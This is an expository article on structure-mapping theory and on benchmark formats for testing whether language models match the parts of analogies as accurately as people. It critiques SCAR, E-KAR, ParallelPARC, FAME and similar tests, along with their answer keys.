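# Testing whether language models map the structure of analogies as accurately as people do

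## What structure-mapping is and how a matching test examines it

An analogy compares two systems whose parts stand in the same relations to one another, even if the systems look nothing alike. A teacher who tells a class that the atom is like the solar system wants the students to pair the nucleus with the sun and the electrons with the planets, and then to use what they know about orbits. Researchers want to know how accurately language models make such pairings compared with people. The usual test, in which the solver pairs off two lists of parts, goes back to structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner published in 1983. French (2002) surveyed computer models of analogy in *The computational modeling of analogy making* and ranked her theory as the most influential work on the subject.

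### Attributes and relations

*Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) shows that counting shared features works for judging plain similarity but not for judging analogy. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. The fact that both tend to be cylindrical doesn't strengthen the analogy. Similarly, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

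Gentner sorts what people know about a system (a domain, such as the atom) by its logical form. An attribute describes a single thing, as in LARGE(sun) or YELLOW(sun). A relation holds between two or more things, as in REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun). Some relations, which Gentner calls higher-order, hold between whole statements. The standard example is CAUSE, as in "the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve around it".

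An analogy maps relations between objects rather than the objects' own attributes. A student who understands the comparison between the solar system and the atom concludes that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow. The distinction is subtler for mass. The nucleus is not massive like the sun, but it is more massive than the electron, just as the sun is more massive than the planets, so that relation carries over.

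Gentner calls a match literal similarity when two systems share both attributes and relations, as our solar system and another star with planets do. She calls it mere appearance when they share only attributes, as a sunflower and the sun do. Gentner places analogy and literal similarity on a continuum. This matters for testing because many good scientific analogies also have some surface similarity, which is a likeness of words, looks or topic that does not depend on the shared relations.

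### The constraints on a mapping

A mapping is the full set of pairs for one analogy. The theory places a few restrictions on which sets are allowed.

One-to-one mapping means that each part of one system has at most one partner in the other. If the sun goes with the nucleus, it cannot also go with the electron. In 1983 Gentner allowed exceptions, but later versions of the theory did not.

Parallel connectivity means that if two relations correspond, the things they relate must correspond too, role for role. Once a reader matches "the planet revolves around the sun" with "the electron revolves around the nucleus", the planet has to go with the electron and the sun with the nucleus. Gentner and Forbus (2025) show how this works with the one-to-one rule in a short example: "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky." Matching the two chases pairs Fido with Fluffy and Fluffy with Squeaky.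 Fluffy can't be paired with Fluffy, even though they are the same individual, because Fluffy has a different role in each sentence.

Systematicity is a preference for connected sets of relations over isolated ones. The sun is more massive than a planet and also hotter than a planet. Both statements are true and have the same form, yet people carry only the first over to the atom. Gentner explains this by what each statement connects to. In the solar system, mass, distance, attraction and motion constrain one another:

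F = G · m(sun) · m(planet) / R² = m(planet) · a(planet) = m(sun) · a(sun)

Here F is the gravitational force, G the gravitational constant, R the distance, m a mass and a an acceleration. If the attraction weakens, the distance grows. If the planet becomes the heavier body, the sun revolves around it. Temperature isn't in these equations, so changing it affects nothing else in them. Equations of the same form hold for the atom, with electric charges in place of the masses that produce the force.

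People do seem to follow this preference. *The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) reviews experiments which found that adults tend to include relations and omit attributes when they interpret analogies, and that they judge an analogy more apt when the two sides share a connected system. Whether higher-order relations deserve special weight is less settled, at least for computer programs. In *SMTB*, Weitekamp and MacLellan (2026) built a matching program that rewards connected relations without favouring nested ones, and they report that it finds mappings about 50% better than the older engine in large nested domains. They argue that whether a relation counts as "higher-order" often depends only on the notation used. Their argument concerns algorithms and does not change the findings about people.

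### The Structure-Mapping Engine and the hand-coding objection

Falkenhainer and colleagues turned the theory into a program, the Structure-Mapping Engine. It takes two descriptions in the notation above and returns one or more scored mappings. Their running example compares water flowing from a beaker through a pipe to a vial with heat flowing from hot coffee along a metal bar to an ice cube.

The program first proposes a match wherever the same relation occurs on both sides, so "greater pressure" and "greater diameter" in the water system both match "greater temperature" in the heat system. It then groups these matches into clusters that obey one-to-one mapping and parallel connectivity, and gives large, deeply nested clusters higher scores. Finally, it merges compatible clusters, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The highest-scoring mapping pairs beaker with coffee, vial with ice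 cube, water with heat and pipe with bar. Another mapping pairs water with coffee, since both are liquids, but scores lower because it includes less matching structure. The program also uses the highest-scoring mapping to infer that a temperature difference causes the heat to flow, just as a pressure difference causes the water to flow.

The problem is the program's input, which its developers wrote themselves. *The Latent Relation Mapping Engine* (Turney, 2008) reprints their description of the solar system, which consists of two objects and twelve statements. One statement is that the sun's greater mass and its attraction together cause the planet to revolve. The developers described the atom in the same vocabulary.

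Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) objected that this skips what they call high-level perception, the work of making sense of a messy situation in terms of concepts. Whoever writes the twelve statements has already decided what matters about the solar system, and aligning them with a similar list is the easy part. Chalmers and colleagues add that each coding choice is somewhat arbitrary and that the results are highly sensitive to these choices. French later pointed out that the engine's description of the atom includes only electrical attraction, that a nucleus and an electron also attract each other by gravity, and that it is hard to know what the program would have concluded had someone added that fact. Chalmers and colleagues also rejected the defence that a separate module could supply the descriptions, because they hold that perception and mapping cannot be separated even in principle.

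Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, replied that the inputs usually contain irrelevant and misleading facts, so the program does have something to select from. The solar system code, for example, includes the temperatures. They also pointed to cases where other programs had produced the descriptions, such as PHINEAS, which used the engine as a component to work out a theory of heat flow by analogy with liquid flow. They agreed that the results depend crucially on the representations.

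The reply deals fairly well with the charge that the inputs held only the right facts. It is weaker on vocabulary, because matching starts from relations that have the same name on both sides, and a person or program has to choose those names. Turney found in 2008 that the newer input systems still relied on much hand-coded knowledge. One sketching program required users to label each part with terms from a store of more than 58,000 hand-coded concepts. In 2025, Gentner and Forbus wrote that the engine had mostly run on descriptions from other systems for two decades.

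### Two lists in, five pairs out

Turney avoided the problem by replacing the coded descriptions with plain words. The solver gets two lists of terms and has to pair them one to one. Turney's solar system problem has seven terms in each list, including relations such as "revolves".

SCAR, a benchmark of 400 scientific analogies that student annotators put together, applies the same format to language models. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Beneath Surface Similarity*, illustrate it with the camera and the eye. The prompt names the two systems, lists five sub-concepts (named parts) of each in shuffled order, and instructs the model to match them one to one. The camera list is film, diaphragm, aperture, lens, black paint. The eye list is iris, choroid, lens, retina, pupil. The correct output is these five pairs:

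| Camera | Eye | Shared role |
|---|---|---|
| Film | Retina | captures the light and turns it into an image or signal |
| Diaphragm | Iris | sets the size of the opening |
| Aperture | Pupil | is the opening that lets light in |
| Lens | Lens | focuses the light |
| Black paint | Choroid | absorbs stray light |

Five parts can be paired one-to-one in 120 ways, and only one matches the answer key, the mapping that the test's makers treat as correct. In the middle rows, the diaphragm surrounds the aperture and changes its size, and the iris does the same to the pupil. A solver who matches those two relations must, by parallel connectivity, pair diaphragm with iris and aperture with pupil. Someone who only notices that all four words have to do with the front of the device could easily pair diaphragm with pupil and aperture with iris.

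The lists contain no relations. Gentner wrote in 1983 that when nobody states which objects correspond, a hearer can work it out from matching relations, and the test relies on that step. The experimenter sees only the pairs and takes correct ones as evidence that the solver found the relations behind them. Some rows provide poor evidence, because a solver can match "lens" with "lens" without knowing any optics.

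The matching format tests alignment, the step that matches the parts of two given systems. Falkenhainer and colleagues divide analogical thinking into three stages: access (retrieving a useful comparison from memory), mapping and inference, and evaluation and use. Sub-concept matching covers only part of the mapping stage.

SCAR doesn't test retrieval, because the prompt names both systems. For people, retrieval is often the hard part. Gentner's encyclopedia entry *Analogy* (2025) describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino in which participants had to argue a case and could draw on popular films they had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Seventy percent used the film when the new situation resembled it on the surface, but only 30% did when the surface resemblance was low, although the underlying analogy was there in both conditions. A solver could therefore score perfectly on SCAR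 and still not think of a camera when trying to understand an eye.

The format also removes much of the work of building a representation. Whoever wrote the problem has already chosen which parts of the camera to list and left out those without a counterpart, such as the shutter. The solver never faces a choice like the one between "more massive" and "hotter", so the format does little to test systematicity. The choice of parts can even determine the right answer. Gentner maps mass to mass, with the nucleus more massive than the electron. Turney's answer key pairs mass with charge, and the list for the atom leaves little alternative, since it includes "charge" but not "mass". Both pairings make physical sense. The solver still has to supply the relations between the listed parts, so the hand-coding objection is much weaker here than it was against the engine.

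A matching test also doesn't measure inference. A model that pairs black paint with the choroid doesn't have to predict what happens to the image in an eye without a choroid. This is a serious omission if the aim is to measure analogical reasoning as a whole, because much of what people want from an analogy is new conclusions.

### Why test language models this way, and why beside people

Language models take ordinary words as input, so nobody has to code a description of the atom for them. They have no built-in machinery for aligning relations, and Gentner and Forbus consider it an open question whether generative AI can process analogies without the help of a symbol system. A matching test provides some evidence on that question, but it measures only whether the model pairs the items correctly.

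Earlier tests of language models mostly used four-term word analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D". Yuan and colleagues thought these tests were too weak. To show this, they took 700 items from E-KAR, a set of word analogies from China's civil service examinations, and asked models to name the relation that holds each analogy together. For "riverbank is to bridge as floor is to stairs", the answer was "linked by". GPT-4, given no worked examples, solved 53% of the analogies and identified 72% of the relations. Of the items it got right on at least one test, it got 60% right on both. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models can solve word analogies without grasping their structure.

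The evidence is weaker than it looks. If both scores come from the same items, the overlap could not have exceeded 74%, because GPT-4 got far fewer analogies than relations right, and it would have been about 44% if the two skills were unrelated. The human overlap of 98.7% was presumably calculated from other answers, because the human accuracies printed beside it, 78% and 86%, allow at most 90%. A better reason to prefer matching is that it requires five parts to fit together at once, whereas a four-term item depends on a single relation.

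A score on such a test means little without a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same items. Turney's program agreed with the answer key on 91.5% of the pairs. His colleagues, working on the same twenty problems, agreed with it on 87.6%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the disagreements with the key are probably due to the problems or the key itself, and no solver could be expected to avoid those.

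A human baseline can also show a model doing worse than people. On the English version of SCAR in 2023, GPT-4 without hints got 73% of single pairs right, against 86% for the human testers. The gap was wider when only analogies with every pair correct were counted, at 59% against 83%. The human figures are averages over just two graduate students, so they are weak evidence of how well people do in general.

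## Choosing the task: matching, generating or selecting

Researchers have tested solvers on analogies by having them match sub-concepts, pick an answer from a few options, find the matching parts in a text, or make up one side of the analogy. These formats differ mainly in how much the solver has to supply. The more the solver supplies, the closer the test comes to what people do when they think of an analogy, and the harder it is to say which answers are right.

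### Four-term word analogies

In a four-term item, the solver sees one pair of words, such as "riverbank" and "bridge", and picks the candidate pair whose words have the same relation, here "floor" and "stairs". The score is the share of correct picks. Yuan and colleagues began their 2023 paper with this format and ran GPT-4 on six published sets. They copied the human scores from the papers behind each set, so the scores come from different groups of people. The last row shows the relation test they built from the E-KAR items.

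| Test (% correct) | GPT-4, no example | GPT-4, one worked example | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-KAR (Chinese civil service exams) | 53.1 | 60.4 | 77.8 |
| BATS (vocabulary and word forms) | 92.4 | 94.0 | 84.9 |
| UNIT 2 (educational material) | 76.3 | 84.2 | 87.5 |
| UNIT 4 (educational material, harder) | 71.3 | 81.7 | 66.7 |
| Google (meaning and grammar) | 98.8 | 100 | 99.4 |
| SAT (US college admission) | 74.8 | 83.7 | 57.0 |
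| Picking the relation behind E-KAR items | 71.7 | 78.5 | 86.4 |

Given one worked example, GPT-4 scored above the human score on four of the six sets, slightly below it on UNIT 2 and far below it on E-KAR.

In the relation test, the solver sees a complete analogy and picks the label for its relation from four options, so the model never has to put the relation into words. For the riverbank item, the correct label was "linked by". The wrong options were "separate" (the opposite meaning), "link" (the same relation in the wrong direction) and "adjacent" (a close but wrong meaning). Two undergraduates averaged 86%, well above GPT-4.

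Yuan and colleagues then combined the two tests in a measure that they call overlap:

overlap = items right on both tests / items right on at least one test

GPT-4's overlap was 60% without an example and 65% with one. The human figure of 98.7% is a poor basis for comparison because it is inconsistent with the human accuracies in the table.

GPT-4's figures are at least consistent, so they can be used to estimate how its results on the two tests overlapped. If both accuracies describe the same items, GPT-4 got about 47 of every 100 items right on both tests, 25 right only on the relation test and 6 right only on the analogy. It identified the relation in nearly nine out of ten analogies that it solved. Most of the mismatch therefore comes from items where GPT-4 picked the correct relation but chose the wrong pair of words. That is close to the opposite of Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that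 models can solve word analogies without grasping their structure.

Later research on how models work internally fits this reading. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) reports that models encode the relation between two words, such as "author of", but often have as much trouble applying it to a new word as encoding it.

Some of E-KAR's difficulty also comes from the items themselves. In *FAME*, Jacob, Shani and Shahaf (2023) describe an item that begins with tea, teapot and teacup. The official answer is talents, school and enterprise, because tea moves from the pot to the cup as talents move from school to an enterprise. The three researchers themselves chose passengers, bus and taxi. In other items, the terms in each set share only a category, as when yellow, red and white are matched with sad, happy and angry. Any colour could pair with any mood, so these items have no structure to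 map.

Even a good four-term item, with its single relation, never requires the solver to keep several pairs consistent with one another.

### Choosing the analogous story

Story tests keep the multiple-choice form but replace the pair of words with a situation. *AnaloBench* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 340 one-sentence stories in 47 groups of analogous stories. For example, "You can't pour from an empty cup" is in the same group as "A fallen tree cannot provide shade". The solver reads one story and picks the most analogous of four others, or the ten most analogous from a bank of 200. Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4 to expand every story into versions of about 10 and about 30 sentences. They score the four-option task by accuracy and the bank task with the usual measures for search engines. They have no human scores for the bank task because the reading would have cost too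 much.

One reason to prefer selection to generation is that when a model writes its own analogies, testers never see the ones it cannot produce. A fixed set of options also keeps the marking objective, since the right story only has to be better than clearly wrong ones.

When the wrong options are clearly wrong, a test can be easy to pass without mapping the analogy. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) compared stories by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. This method does no mapping, yet it picked the right story in 78% of 18 problems, against 84.7% for people. There was almost no correlation (−0.03) between how hard the problems were for people and how hard they were for the embeddings.

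Carefully chosen wrong options can block this shortcut. In *ARN*, Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues (2024) gave solvers a story and two candidates, and controlled how much each candidate resembled the original in characters, goals, actions and places. An embedding model chose the analogous story 84% of the time when only that story resembled the original in these features, and 1% of the time when only the other one did. Testing only the first combination would have wrongly suggested that the model grasped analogy.

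Even with good answer options, a multiple-choice question doesn't test the mapping directly, because the solver only has to pick a letter. For example, Sourati and colleagues count two stories as analogous when they illustrate the same proverb. A solver who recognises "no pain, no gain" in both can answer correctly without working out which character in one story corresponds to which in the other.

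### Paragraphs with relation triples

Sultan, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *ParallelPARC*, built a set of paragraph-length analogies that records the shared relations as well. Each item pairs descriptions of two scientific processes and lists matching triples of the form (entity, verb, entity). One item compares an erupting volcano with an exploding boiler:

| Volcano | Boiler |
|---|---|
| magma heats underground water | steam heats liquid |
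| pressure builds inside the volcano | pressure builds inside the boiler |
| magma pushes against the walls of the volcano | steam pushes against the walls of the boiler |

A tester could shuffle the two columns and ask the solver to align them. Once two triples are matched, parallel connectivity determines the pairs, so magma goes with steam and underground water with liquid. The tester can count either the correctly matched triples or the pairs that follow from them.

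The triples already state the relations, so the solver has less to work out than with bare lists of parts. The verbs can also reveal the answer. In the volcano item, the solver only has to match "heats" with "heats". Other items vary the wording slightly, as with "convert" and "transform".

Language models wrote most of this material. Sultan and colleagues took 390 process titles from an existing collection and had GPT-3.5 propose three analogous processes for each title in each of four broad fields. GPT-3.5 first listed the shared relations and then wrote a paragraph around them. When the researchers tried a single prompt for both steps, GPT-3.5 tended to return the original paragraph with the nouns swapped. After they dropped candidates with fewer than three relations, 4,288 remained. Crowdworkers labelled a sample, and the researchers estimated from it that fewer than 30% of the candidates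 were real analogies. GPT-4 then rated how likely each remaining candidate was to be an analogy, and workers checked those with the highest and lowest ratings. The final set has 310 analogies, each approved by all three workers who judged it.

The workers' unanimous approval doesn't guarantee that the physics is right, because they were told to go by the relations in the text and ignore their own knowledge. In the paragraph, steam does the heating, which keeps the triples parallel, but in an ordinary boiler a flame heats the water and produces steam. A solver who knows this might hesitate to pair magma with steam and lose marks for it.

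Sultan and colleagues tested whether people and models could recognise an analogy from the paragraphs alone. They didn't ask either group to align the triples. In the yes/no version, half of the second paragraphs were analogous to the first, a quarter were random, and a quarter were distractors in which GPT-4 had swapped two dependent events. One item pairs bat echolocation with submarine sonar. In its distractor, the submarine interprets the echo before it sends any sound, so the individual relations are still there but the order of cause and effect is wrong.

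| Correct (%) | Analogies | Random paragraphs | Swapped order | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 95.2 | 92.9 | 34.8 | 79.5 |
| People, no examples | 58 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| GPT-4, after five of its mistakes | 86.5 | 98.1 | 40.7 | 78 |
| People, after seeing mistakes | 95 | 100 | 80 | 92.5 |

GPT-4 and people have nearly equal totals in the first two rows, but they made opposite errors. GPT-4 accepted most of the distractors, while people rejected all of them along with 42% of the real analogies. Seeing their mistakes helped people a great deal but didn't help GPT-4. Sultan and colleagues report that people scored about 13 points higher than GPT-4, comparing people after this guidance with GPT-4 before it.

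That lead is a rough figure for several reasons. People answered only 40 items after guidance, 10 of them distractors, while GPT-4 answered 620. The human score is also a majority vote of three, which evens out individual mistakes. GPT-4 probably scored higher on real analogies (95%) because it had helped choose the candidates that became the 310. Success on the distractors may also depend more on noticing the order of events within one text than on comparing two. For example, a reader can reject a text in which a submarine interprets an echo before making a sound without looking at the text about bats.

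If the only two similar options are the correct paragraph and its near-identical twin, solvers can work out that the answer is one of those two. In the four-option version, Sultan and colleagues prevented this with a detail worth copying: they added a swapped twin of a random paragraph, so that the options formed two similar pairs. GPT-4 scored 95.5% with random wrong options and 83.2% in this harder version, while people scored 100% and 96%.

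### Matching lists, with and without leftovers

Bare lists of parts, as in the camera and eye problem, again leave out the relations. A program can mark the answer against the key without human judgement, which is a large practical advantage. The format is also now within reach of models, since the best of twelve that researchers tested in 2026 completed 78% of SCAR's analogies without an error.

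The weakness of a matching task is that every part is guaranteed a partner. A solver who knows four of the five pairs can get the fifth by elimination, and real systems have many parts with no counterpart.

Jacob and colleagues dropped the guarantee that every part has a partner. Their program, FAME, accepts lists of different lengths and may leave parts unpaired. In one of their examples, the first list is sun, Earth, gravity and Newton, the second is nucleus, electron and electricity, and the correct answer leaves Newton unpaired. Allowing unpaired parts makes the answer much harder to guess, because two lists of seven have 5,040 complete pairings but about 131,000 mappings in total when partial ones count.

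Marking then needs a rule for parts that the solver pairs but the answer key leaves unpaired. If these pairs are not penalised, the best strategy is to pair everything. FAME's search has a similar problem. It adds pairs as long as the total similarity between relations grows, and that similarity can never be negative. This rule therefore gives a reason to leave a part out only if the search finds no similar relation for it.

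Jacob and colleagues recruited 304 people to compare with FAME but told them to pair every part with exactly one other, so the study doesn't show how well people handle parts that have no counterpart.

### Finding the parts in running text

In all the formats so far, someone else has picked out the parts. In what Yuan and colleagues call the open version of SCAR, the model gets the names of the two systems and a background description of about 150 words for each. It has to extract the parts from these descriptions and pair them.

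An exact answer key no longer works, because a model can offer good pairs that the annotators never thought of. Yuan and colleagues therefore marked two things separately. Recall is the share of the pairs in the key that the model found, which a program can count. Precision is the share of the model's pairs that are correct, and for this two annotators judged the answers for 50 analogies by hand. They agreed closely (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). The usual way to combine the two numbers is the F1 score:

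F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model answers the camera problem by pairing film with retina, aperture with pupil, lens with lens, and lens cap with eyelid. It has found three of the five pairs in the key, so recall is 60%. If the annotators accept the lens cap pair, precision is 100% and F1 is 75%. F1 then combines two standards of correctness, because the lens cap pair counts as correct for precision but does not raise recall.

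Yuan and colleagues tested InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4 this way in 2023. The models had low recall but higher precision, which the researchers took as evidence that models can form sensible new pairs. They report no human scores for this version, so we can't tell whether people would have found more of the pairs in the answer key.

The open task is also easier than it sounds, because the model searches a short text that already contains the answers. ChatGPT wrote these background descriptions from Wikipedia abstracts, with instructions to include every part on the annotators' list. An ordinary encyclopedia article on the camera would mention far more parts and might leave out the black paint.

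Other researchers have extracted the parts from texts not written for the purpose. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes Sultan and Shahaf's 2022 method for descriptions of processes. It assumes that two entities correspond if similar questions apply to them in their own texts, then searches for the best overall mapping.

### Generating the missing side

Generation leaves the most to the solver. In *Teaching Through Analogies*, Barakat and Kochmar (2026) gave twelve language models the system a student wants to understand and its sub-concepts, but only the name of the familiar system. For example, given the atom with its nucleus, electrons and energy levels, and the name "solar system", a model should produce the sun, the planets and the orbital distances.

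To mark the answers, Barakat and Kochmar computed an embedding of each generated part and each part in SCAR's key. They then measured how similar the two embeddings were, on a scale where 1 means identical direction, and counted the answer as right at 0.7 or above:

semantic match accuracy = parts with similarity of at least 0.7 / all parts

The twelve models averaged 0.298. The average rose to 0.412 when the models also got background descriptions, and every model improved. The best were two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, both at 0.47.

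Part of that gain may come from copying, since ChatGPT wrote these SCAR descriptions to include all the listed parts. A model that reads "orbital distance" in a description of the solar system has a good chance of producing that phrase, which is in the answer key. On matching, all twelve models did slightly worse with descriptions. That would make sense if descriptions help mainly by supplying words, since a matching task already provides them.

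Barakat and Kochmar report scores of 0.47 for generation and 0.78 for matching, but the gap doesn't reliably measure how much harder generation is, partly because the generation scores depend on a threshold. They say they chose 0.7 as a rule of thumb and did not validate it. A lower threshold would raise every generation score, and the data don't show where it should be set.

In another part of the same paper, models had to propose whole familiar systems for a given target, and Barakat and Kochmar used the same embedding model with a lower cut-off of 0.374. They had looked at cases where SCAR contains several accepted sources for one target and found that pairs of these sources had an average similarity of only 0.368. They concluded that even a cut-off of 0.5 would reject many valid analogies. This shows that good answers can have low similarity scores. It doesn't prove that 0.7 is too strict,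 because two different sources for one target can reasonably be less similar than two names for one part.

Embeddings also measure similarity of meaning, while an analogy depends on roles. A model might name a part that plays the right role but score below 0.7 because the name is unexpected. It might also pass by naming a closely related part that plays the wrong role. Matching avoids both problems because the solver can only choose from the listed words.

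Semantic match accuracy is also measured per part, whereas the matching score counts an analogy only if every pair is right. SCAR's analogies have four pairs on average. If a model got each part right 41% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete only about 3% of four-part analogies. Errors within one analogy probably cluster, so the true figure would be higher, but on this count the table makes generation look better than it is. The strict threshold may make it look worse, so these numbers don't establish how large the real difference between the tasks is.

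A human baseline would help, provided the same program marked the people's answers. People's answers to open questions vary a lot. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) draws on 26,265 human answers to four-term analogies with the last word missing, including 9,136 different completions. Jacob and colleagues gave people five mappings, each with one part left blank. For one mapping, most people gave similar answers, but others wrote "treasure chest", "jewelry box" or "car", which the researchers considered appropriate. Many of these people would fail a test that compares their answer with a single phrase. A model's score of 0.47 could therefore be well below the human level or close to it.

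### A rule for choosing

A tester should give the solver everything except the step being tested. If the solver also has to supply other parts, a wrong answer could come from an error in any of them.

| Question about the solver | Format | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Does it notice that two situations are analogous? | Choosing among stories or paragraphs | Include wrong options that look more like the original than the right one does |
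| Does it know which part plays which role? | Matching two complete lists | Avoid parts whose names give the pair away |
| Can it tell which parts have no counterpart? | Matching lists with leftovers | Penalise pairs that the key leaves out |
| Can it find the relevant parts by itself? | Pairing parts from running text | Use texts that nobody wrote around the answer key |
| Can it come up with a counterpart? | Generating the missing side | Have people judge the answers, and mark human answers the same way |

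Matching two lists is the preferable task for testing whether models map the structure of analogies as accurately as people do. Models and people can work from identical lists with the same limited set of possible answers, and no judge has to decide whether an unexpected answer is a good one. Lists in which some items have no match would be a stricter test, but researchers would first have to measure how well people do on them.

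## Writing the analogies and the answer key

A program can mark a matching test because people settled the answers beforehand. If they made a mistake, a solver who understands the analogy loses marks. If two answers are equally good but the key accepts only one, the marks depend partly on luck.

### How SCAR was made

Yuan and colleagues hired five undergraduates, one each from computer science, history, physics, biology and chemistry. The students read guidelines on structure-mapping theory to learn how to spot an analogy by its relations. The researchers also gave them scientific analogies from a few websites to start from, such as Rutherford's idea of the atom as a miniature solar system. The students then used their knowledge of the field to write analogies, choose the parts of each system and pair them. They also marked each system's domain. The researchers removed duplicates and reviewed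 the rest for correctness and plausibility.

| SCAR | Number |
|---|---|
| Analogies | 400 |
| Different systems | 632 |
| Domains | 13 |
| Pairs | 1,615 |
| Different pairs | 1,555 |
| Average pairs per analogy | 4.04 |

The 400 analogies have 800 places for a system, so some systems appear more than once. The analogies also vary a good deal in size. Yuan and colleagues counted 3,159 four-term word analogies that could be made by combining two pairs from the same analogy. If every analogy had four pairs, each would yield six combinations, for a total of 2,400, so some analogies must be well above the average size.

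Besides the background descriptions from ChatGPT, each pair comes with an explanation by GPT-4, such as why film corresponds to the retina. Two annotators judged 69.35% of these explanations accurate, with close agreement (a kappa of 0.93), and the students who had written the analogies corrected the other 495. The paper's running text gives 1,614 pairs, but 495 inaccurate explanations and an accuracy of 69.35% fit a total of 1,615.

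Checking the explanations did not independently check the pairs. GPT-4 was given the finished pairs and asked why they formed an analogy, so it would have justified a bad pair too. The students who corrected the explanations had also made the key. Yuan and colleagues report no step in which someone paired the lists without seeing the answers and the researchers then revised the key. The two graduate students who later took the English test disagreed with the key on about one pair in seven, and the researchers don't report how many of those disagreements came from errors in the key.

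For the Chinese version, three native speakers corrected a machine translation from Google. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2022) were stricter when they translated the *E-KAR* exam questions from Chinese into English. They removed or rewrote questions that depended on idioms, poems or other cultural knowledge, and the set shrank from 1,655 to 1,251. Scientific terms should be easier to translate than poems, but some of SCAR's English items look like translations themselves. One has the title "Limit Modification", apparently a literal rendering of the Chinese for restriction modification, the system bacteria use to cut up foreign DNA. Another compares the tide to a lift and pairs "ebb and flow" with the lift's decline, although the phrase means both the fall and the rise of the tide.

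### Testing the key on other people, or asking experts to agree

Turney also wrote his own answers, but then checked them against other people's. Ten of his twenty problems are scientific analogies from a 1995 book by Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard. The other ten are everyday metaphors that George Lakoff and Mark Johnson described, such as talking about an argument as a war. The lists have five to nine terms, seven on average, for 140 pairs in all.

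Turney invited colleagues at his institute to solve the problems in their web browsers. The instructions included a solved example comparing a horse to a car, in which legs map to wheels, hay to gasoline, the brain to the driver and dung to exhaust. Of the 39 people who started, 22 finished, and he used only their answers. For each of the 140 pairs, at least half of them chose the partner he had intended. The mapping with the most votes matched his key on all twenty problems.

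Turney calls this strong support for the key. It does show that his answers were the most popular among people who finished. The instructions asked anyone who found them unclear to stop, so some of the 17 who left may have understood the task differently.

The percentages for single pairs are more useful than the overall result because they show which parts of a key need a second look. Two pairs got only 50%. One of them, "low" with "red", belongs to an analogy between sound and light in which the key also pairs high with violet, loud with bright and quiet with dim. Pairing low with red fits the physics, since a low note and red light both have low frequencies. Only five people failed to pair quiet with dim, so at most five can have paired low with dim. At least six of the eleven who missed "red" therefore chose something else, most likely violet. They probably knew that pitch should go with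 colour but not which way round, in which case the key is right and those people lacked a fact. SCAR includes six of Turney's seven pairs for this analogy, leaving out the seventh because it consists of the names of the two systems.

The other 50% pair, "cheap" with "quick", comes from the metaphor that time is money, whose lists also include "effective" and "efficient". A cheap purchase takes little money, as a quick job takes little time. But someone could reasonably pair "cheap" with "efficient", since both mean getting by on little, and "effective" with "quick". Here, no fact about the world rules out the alternative. Turney kept both pairs in the key.

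Jacob and colleagues started from 40 four-term analogies between distant topics, such as "answer is to riddle as key is to lock", and asked three experts to work together to add further pairs. The experts couldn't agree on any addition for four of the analogies, so the researchers dropped those and kept 36. These "extended" problems are still small, with an average of 3.3 parts per side. Since each must have at least three, about two thirds or more have exactly three.

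Dropping disputed items gives a cleaner key than a vote does, but it also removes the cases where mapping is hardest. And because the experts worked as a group, nobody knows whether each would have found the same pairs alone. (Jacob and colleagues also had a separate set of problems, written by ten volunteers, which by coincidence also came to 36 after an expert discarded four. They used it to tune their program, so it can't double as a test of that program.)

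*Scientific and Creative Analogies in Pretrained Language Models* (Czinczoll, Yannakoudakis and colleagues, 2022) combined Turney's twenty problems with 45 new ones, nearly all metaphors. Three metaphor experts identified the typical roles in each domain before looking for counterparts. The paper's example of argument as war pairs the debater with the combatant, the topic with the battleground and rhetoric with manoeuvre. Turney's version pairs the debater with the soldier and logic with the weapon, and has no battleground. Both keys are sensible, so careful writers can agree on an analogy and still list different parts of it.

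### How a key can be wrong or not unique

The simplest fault an analogy can have is two parts that play the same role. Jacob and colleagues point to an E-KAR item in which "ice" and "fog" correspond to "grass" and "tree". The official reason is that ice and fog are forms of one substance, and grass and trees are both plants. On that reasoning, "ice" could just as well correspond to "tree" and "fog" to "grass".

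SCAR has a less obvious example in its analogy between chemistry and cooking, which pairs temperature with heat and pressure with "firepower", presumably the strength of the flame. But a stronger flame raises the temperature, so a solver could easily pair temperature with firepower and pressure with heat. The same item pairs the concentration of a reactant with the size of the food, though a chemist would more naturally compare the size of the pieces to the surface area of a solid reactant.

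An answer key is also harder to justify when a list includes both a whole and one of its parts. Another SCAR item matches a computer's operating system with a city's mayor, and the resource manager with municipal facilities. Managing resources is one of an operating system's main functions, and mayors do it too, so a solver who pairs the resource manager with the mayor has found a real shared role but gets two pairs wrong. SCAR's comparison of the immune system to an army has a similar overlap. It matches lymphoid tissue with the base and "regulatory organs" with headquarters. The explanation identifies the regulatory organs as the thymus and bone marrow, which biologists also classify as lymphoid organs.

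In other cases the science is loose but the answer is still unique. Barakat and Kochmar reprint a SCAR record that compares the respiratory system to an engine:

| Respiratory system | Engine |
|---|---|
| Oxygen | Fuel |
| Lungs | Combustion chamber |
| Breathing muscles | Piston |

An engine burns fuel with oxygen, and the body does much the same with food, mostly in its cells rather than in the lungs. Turney's problem on combustion and respiration correctly pairs fuel with food and oxygen with oxygen, but SCAR's key pairs fuel with oxygen. This error does little harm on the matching test, because SCAR's engine list contains no oxygen and a solver who knows the biology will still pick fuel for lack of a better option. It does more harm when a model has to generate the engine's parts itself. "Air" would be a better counterpart to oxygen than "fuel", but the program would probably mark it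 wrong.

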